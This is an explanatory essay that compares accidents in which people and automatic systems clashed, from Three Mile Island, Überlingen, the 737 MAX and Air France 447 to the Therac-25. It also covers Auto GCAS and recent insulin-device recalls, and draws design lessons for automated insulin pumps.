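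The automatic system acted correctly, although it was responding to little more than low pressure. The operators had hundreds of readings but relied on a misleading one, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. Their training had taught them never to let it fill completely. In normal operation, a high level in this tank means that there is plenty of water in the reactor too. But the water in the reactor was now boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the tank while the top of the core was uncovered. The NRC notes that no instrument showed how much water covered the core.

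A light on the control panel also misled them. It went out when the system sent the signal to close the relief valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The falling pressure should have warned the operators of a leak, but more than 100 alarms had gone off and nothing on the panel separated the important ones from the rest.

The operators' mistake resembles that of a controller with a misplaced blood pressure sensor, since they relied on a proxy that no longer tracked the quantity that mattered. Unlike the controller, they had other evidence and could have noticed that it contradicted the proxy.

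Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977. They interfered with the emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open, apparently because they too relied on the rising level. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so little harm followed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that an engineer at the manufacturer, a regulator and an outside engineer had each recognized the danger more than a year before the 1979 accident, but nobody had warned the plants. The commission therefore did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. One NRC official told it that the industry had assumed "the operator was a force for good", so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious.

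In the weeks after the accident, the NRC told plants of this type not to override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would be unsafe. Before cutting the emergency cooling, operators generally had to confirm that the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. Operators could still override the systems, but they now needed a measurement directly relevant to the core's safety. Broader reforms of training and control room design followed.

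### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS computers exchange data and choose opposite manoeuvres, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the final minutes.

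| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alert warns controllers in Karlsruhe, but they can't reach Zurich, which is responsible for both aircraft, by phone |
| 43 | The Zurich controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |

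The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both descended. The controller's order was late but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. The aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

TCAS had the better information, because the two computers had coordinated their instructions and the controller could not see them. The controller was alone on duty, covering two workstations while technicians worked on the radar and phone systems. That work had also disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The Tupolev's crew had instructions from both TCAS and the controller, and the copilot twice questioned the descent. But nobody in the cockpit pointed out that TCAS had priority, and nobody seems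 to have considered that the Boeing was probably receiving the opposite instruction.

The Tupolev's operating manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, and international rules left pilots to judge whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The BFU objected that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In October 2002 it recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. International rules now require this. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, makes an exception for basic dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

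TCAS could also reverse its instructions, but the version on these aircraft did so only under strict conditions, including that the aircraft had already crossed in height by more than 100 feet. Because both were descending together, they never met these conditions. A later version handles this situation better.

A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had been a warning here as well. A trainee controller's instruction to one airliner conflicted with TCAS, but the pilots saw each other in time (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

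Something similar can happen with an insulin pump. Suppose that glucose is 120 mg/dL above target and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40. The pump gives the 3 units needed, and the wearer, who hasn't noticed, injects another 3 with a pen. Either dose alone would have been right, but together they are a dangerous overdose. The pump can allow for the injection only if the wearer enters it. In a case like this, a clear rule about who acts matters more than which of the two is better at choosing the dose.

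### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in Indonesia and the other by Ethiopian Airlines, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too high. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

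According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore responded to a danger that didn't exist by moving the tail surface that controls the aircraft's balance, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Whenever the pilots countered this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

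The pilots were right that the nose should not go down, and the other sensor was working. But they could not have recognized MCAS, because their manuals did not mention it. They could have stopped it with a pair of switches that cut the electric power to the tail adjustment. The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, used those switches and landed safely in Jakarta. A third pilot was in the cockpit on that flight, which probably helped. That crew's fault report did not describe everything that had happened, so the next crew took off without knowing how the earlier crew had saved the aircraft.

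Before the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel meant to replace the electric system. They apparently switched the power back on to get the nose up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The crew needed a workable way to fly without the automation as well as a way to stop it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted MCAS command, and had tested this assumption in a simulator. But the tests left out the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The crews in the accidents had to diagnose the problem while dealing with all of these at once. A manufacturer testing whether nurses notice a faulty pump could make the same mistake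 by simulating the fault without the false alarms that would accompany it.

US regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator.

### Qantas Flight 72

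One faulty unit can cause an accident even in an aircraft that carries three. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief spikes of false data to other systems. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, found that the flight computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

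The automatic system received correct data, since ATSB investigators found that the other two units were working correctly. The fault was in how the flight computers combined the readings. The bad unit did not mark its data as invalid, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. After a spike, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, which normally filtered the spike out. But if a second spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers could use the false reading.

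The pilots knew that the aircraft did not need to dive. They skillfully regained control, which protected the aircraft from further danger, and later landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. But they could not have prevented the injuries. FlightGlobal reports that the first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. A second, milder command came nearly three minutes later. Only better software or fastened seatbelts could have protected passengers from the first drop.

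Airbus redesigned the algorithm. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, the dive was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw led to a nose-down command, and investigators never found out what triggered the false data. No reasonable amount of test flying would have revealed a fault this rare, and no pilot would have had practice in dealing with it.

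### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, another A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. When the speed readings no longer agreed, the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, when the wings lose much of their lift. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, and all 228 people on board died.

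The French investigation bureau's final report (2012) found that the automatic system correctly detected the fault. The speed readings were unreliable for only about a minute. The pilots still had accurate readings of the aircraft's attitude and engine thrust, and could have held both steady until reliable speed readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and never clearly understood what had happened.

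The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the warning, though the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose made matters worse.

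Neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or to respond to unreliable speed readings there. The investigators recommended this training and asked regulators to consider an instrument that shows the angle of attack directly. Airlines also replaced the type of speed sensor involved.

On Flight 447, the automatic system fell back to giving the pilots full control immediately, at night and in turbulence. Holding the last attitude and thrust for a minute would probably have been safer, just as it may be safer for a pump to continue at its last safe rate than to stop. On another flight, though, the last settings might have been dangerous. The Qantas crew also had to take over from a computer with bad data, but it was obvious that their aircraft was moving wrongly, while the Flight 447 pilots had to work that out.

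### A system that waits until the last moment

In all these cases, people either stopped an automatic system or had to take over from one. With the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on some US fighter aircraft, the computer takes over from the pilot to prevent an imminent crash. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

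Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may faint during a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget their height. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, September 2016) describes the fourth confirmed rescue by the automatic ground collision avoidance system, of a pilot who had lost consciousness. A warning could not have helped that pilot, who was unable to respond to it.

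AFRL explains that the system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant. On the F-16 it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. A simple calculation gives an idea of how late that can be. If the wings are already level and gravity uses up about one of those five units, the height needed to pull out of a dive is roughly

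$$h = \frac{v^2}{4g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\gamma$ the angle of the dive. The table uses a speed of 250 metres per second and compares the computer with a pilot who needs two more seconds to notice the danger and react.

| Angle of dive | Lowest height at which the computer can start pulling up | Time left before impact if nobody acts | Lowest height at which the pilot must notice the danger |
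|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 0.6 seconds | 110 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 1.7 seconds | 460 m |
| 60° | 800 m | 3.7 seconds | 1,230 m |

A real system needs some margin for rolling the aircraft and for errors in the terrain map, but the computer can still wait until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up. If the pilot hasn't acted by then, the pilot has probably fainted or not seen the ground, which the computer could not detect from the map alone. A system that acted several seconds earlier would often interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

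The designers put avoiding harm and not obstructing the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system they found a nuisance. According to Defence Blog, the system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can still override it.

AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes in the F-16. AFRL developed the system, but others are adopting it too. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will begin installing it on two of its aircraft types.

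In November 2026, a US safety committee warned that private pilots' overreliance on the autopilot and loss of manual flying skill can contribute to fatal collisions with the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Auto GCAS avoids this loss of practice by leaving ordinary flying to the pilot.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died. It delivered a dose that a person had prescribed and did not adjust it to the patient's response, so it was not a closed-loop device. But the operator had to supervise it and could not tell when it had gone wrong.

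*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account. The Therac-25 could treat patients with X-rays or an electron beam. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in place before the beam came on. In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within a few seconds. The software registered only part of the change, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way.

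The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, which normally meant a minor problem. It also indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. The operator was used to frequent harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but investigators later estimated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000.

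Only the patient had the right information, having felt something like an electric shock, and was trying to get up when the second dose came. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day, and the intercom was broken. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. After a second accident there a few weeks later, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out which sequence of keys triggered the fault and how fast it had to be typed.

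Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use the Therac-25 as a case study in what a supervisor needs to know. They call the operator's knowledge sound if its facts and inferences are true, and adequate if the operator can always recognize when the system is in an unacceptable state. As an example of inadequate knowledge, they imagine an aircraft with a single light for "wheels up". When the light is off, the pilot can't tell whether the wheels have locked in place or are still moving.

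The operator in Tyler had neither kind of knowledge. The screen showed a false dose, and no reading distinguished a harmless pause from a lethal overdose. More attention or more skill in radiation treatment would not have helped. Three Mile Island was less extreme, because the relief valve's light was misleading but other instruments indicated the leak.

The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had some of the same software errors, but its independent circuits prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left most of these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. After the accidents, it corrected the software and added hardware that could shut off the beam independently, a protection that asking operators to be more careful could not provide.

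### Recent reports on insulin devices

Modern recalls seldom come with an investigation as detailed as an aircraft accident report, but some describe the fault clearly. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors from one production line could give false low readings. By then it had reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to Control Global's *Medical device control system cyber incidents have injured and killed people*. The sensors may be connected with these events, but nobody has established that they caused all of them.

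A false low reading from a glucose sensor can harm people with or without an automated pump. A wearer who trusts it may eat sugar or skip a dose of insulin. If the sensor guides a pump, the controller will reduce the insulin. The wearer can catch the error only with separate evidence, such as a finger-prick test or a lack of symptoms at a reading that should cause them.

The other report concerns a phone app that worked with Tandem's insulin pumps, including those that run the Control-IQ algorithm. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and each restart led to extra wireless communication that drained the pump's battery. If the pump shut down, insulin delivery stopped. Control Global reports 224 injuries by April 2024. Tandem corrected the app.

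The controller calculated the dose correctly, but the automation stopped, and the wearer, who might be asleep, had to notice and restore the insulin. Neither a controller's good results in trials nor the wearer's knowledge of diabetes protects against this kind of failure. An early battery warning loud enough to wake someone helps.

Control Global classes both cases as "cyber incidents", but neither involved an attack. One was a manufacturing fault and the other an ordinary software error.

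### What accident reports leave out

Investigators learn about a failure mainly when nobody corrected it in time. If a type of device fails 1,000 times a year and operators catch 98% of the failures, the other 20 cause accidents, and all 20 reports will describe an operator who missed the problem. Someone who read only the reports might decide to remove the operator, which would turn 20 accidents into 1,000. Reports can also understate the value of automation, since a collision that TCAS prevents rarely makes the news.

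Some rescues come to light only because of a later disaster. The safe Lion Air flight to Jakarta is known in detail because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. After Flight 447, the French investigators looked at 13 earlier flights on which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and all of those crews had kept control. Losing the speed readings was therefore usually survivable, which the accident alone would not have suggested. Investigators still cannot calculate a success rate from these flights, because other crews may have had the same problem without reporting it.

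Hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. Readers of accounts of Three Mile Island learn about the stuck valve early, but the operators had to find it among more than 100 alarms. Even expert investigators with all the recordings can disagree about who should have acted differently. Russia argued in a statement added to the German report on Überlingen that the Boeing's crew, who were on the same radio frequency and could hear the order to the Tupolev, had a real chance of avoiding the collision. Switzerland, whose controller had given that order, pointed out that the Tupolev had descended below the height he assigned.

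Rescues are also easier to count in aviation than in medicine, because engineers can calculate an aircraft's path over the next few seconds very accurately. If Auto GCAS pulls a fighter up 200 metres above the ground, the Air Force can conclude from the recorded speed and angle, with some confidence, that it would otherwise have crashed. If an insulin pump stops delivery at three in the morning and glucose levels off at 75 mg/dL, nobody can be sure how far it would otherwise have fallen, since the wearer might have woken up and eaten something.

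The same uncertainty makes it difficult for an insulin pump to copy the strategy of waiting until the last moment. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and stopping the insulin takes 40 minutes to have an effect, glucose will fall by another 80 mg/dL. To keep it above 70, the pump has to stop insulin at 150. Many falls that pass through 150 would have levelled off harmlessly, so the pump will often stop insulin that the person needed. It can't wait for clearer evidence, and the wearer's failure to act provides none, because at 150 the wearer has nothing to respond to yet.
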